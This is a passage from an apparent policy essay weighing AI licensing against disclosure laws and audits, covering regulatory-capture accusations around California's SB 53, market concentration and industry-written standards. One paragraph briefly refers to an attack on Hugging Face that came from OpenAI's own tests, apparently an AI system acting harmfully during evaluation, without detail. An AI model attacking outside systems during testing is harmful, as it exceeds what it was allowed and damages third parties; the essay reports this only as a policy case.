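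The figures support that conclusion. If costs fell as fast as they did for image classifiers, a training run that cost $140 million today would cost less than $1 million in just over nine years, and Anthropic's recent progress with algorithms suggests that costs may fall faster for language models. But a delay of a few years could still be valuable. Microsoft wants governments and companies to use the time between a breakthrough and its wider spread to repair software, protect infrastructure and improve the screening of orders for genetic material. A three-year delay could prevent a disaster if that work takes two years, but would only postpone it if nobody does the work.

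Licensing could not protect established companies if everyone ignored it, so the claim that it would be unenforceable is also in some tension with the claim that it would concentrate the market. Both can be true if honest start-ups obey while criminals and foreign laboratories don't, which would be the worst result. But the developers that build the most capable models first are few, well known and mostly American, so a licence would be easier to enforce against them than against the companies that copy them later.

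Howard's more basic objection was that "developing a model cannot be a harmful activity", because a model does nothing until somebody uses it. He argued that the law should regulate use instead. The attack on Hugging Face is a difficult case for this view because it came from OpenAI's own tests. If a test counts as use, a law on use would have to cover work inside the laboratory, much as a licence does.

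Less competition can have some benefits when a technology is dangerous, though the critics usually treat it as purely harmful. If each frontier developer had an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe every year, the chance that at least one would do so in a given year would be 9.6% with five developers and 18.3% with ten. More competitors may also increase the pressure to release models quickly. VandeHei and Allen interpret the companies' calls for limits as a sign that they don't trust themselves or each other in an unregulated race.

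Concentration has its own dangers, including some to safety. Kapoor and Narayanan pointed out that when thousands of products depend on one model, a single flaw affects all of them. If every employer used the same model to screen applicants, one mistaken judgement could shut a person out of every job. Howard feared that a few companies with full access to the most powerful models might become more powerful than any state. The 2% figure is also invented, and a company with no serious rivals might become careless.

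The fourth premise depends on how licensing compares with incident reports and outside audits, not with having no rules. Guha and colleagues argue that these measures would let government learn about risks without greatly expanding its capacity. Licensing has to improve on them by enough to justify its extra burden. It probably would for the few irreversible dangers that tests can already detect, but the critics have the better argument about the rest.

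### The same accusation against disclosure laws

Supporters of disclosure laws face the accusation too. In October 2025, about two weeks after California enacted SB 53 with Anthropic's support, Sacks accused the company of using fear to achieve regulatory capture and blamed it for state regulation that was hurting start-ups. Amodei replied that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers and that SB 53 spared smaller companies.

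The accusation is weak as a description of SB 53's direct effects, because the law neither delays newcomers nor gives them the heavier duties. It could still help a company that was already publishing its safety practices, by making other large developers that had published less do the same work. OpenAI's behaviour doesn't fit the accusation neatly either, since the company first opposed SB 53. But by the time it asked California to strengthen the law, it had already paid to comply and may have wanted its rivals to face the same rules.

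A better version of the accusation is that disclosure prepares the way for stricter laws. Amodei himself describes disclosure as a way to gather evidence for later rules and prepare for a faster response. Anthropic supported SB 53 in 2025 and, less than a year later, called for a power to block models. This is a reason to examine each new proposal on its merits, including which developers it exempts and how long it makes the others wait. But it doesn't justify rejecting disclosure, because the published evidence could also show that stricter rules are unnecessary.

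Private standards deserve at least as much suspicion, although opponents of regulation have been less wary of them. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the companies' voluntary commitments with the White House "in many ways a positive step". But if hospitals, banks and insurers insisted on standards these companies write, a newcomer might need to meet them before it could find customers. Google's proposal carries a similar risk because the industry would pay for the body that receives every developer's certification. Government supervision would help only if a new company could appeal to an official who did not depend on that money.
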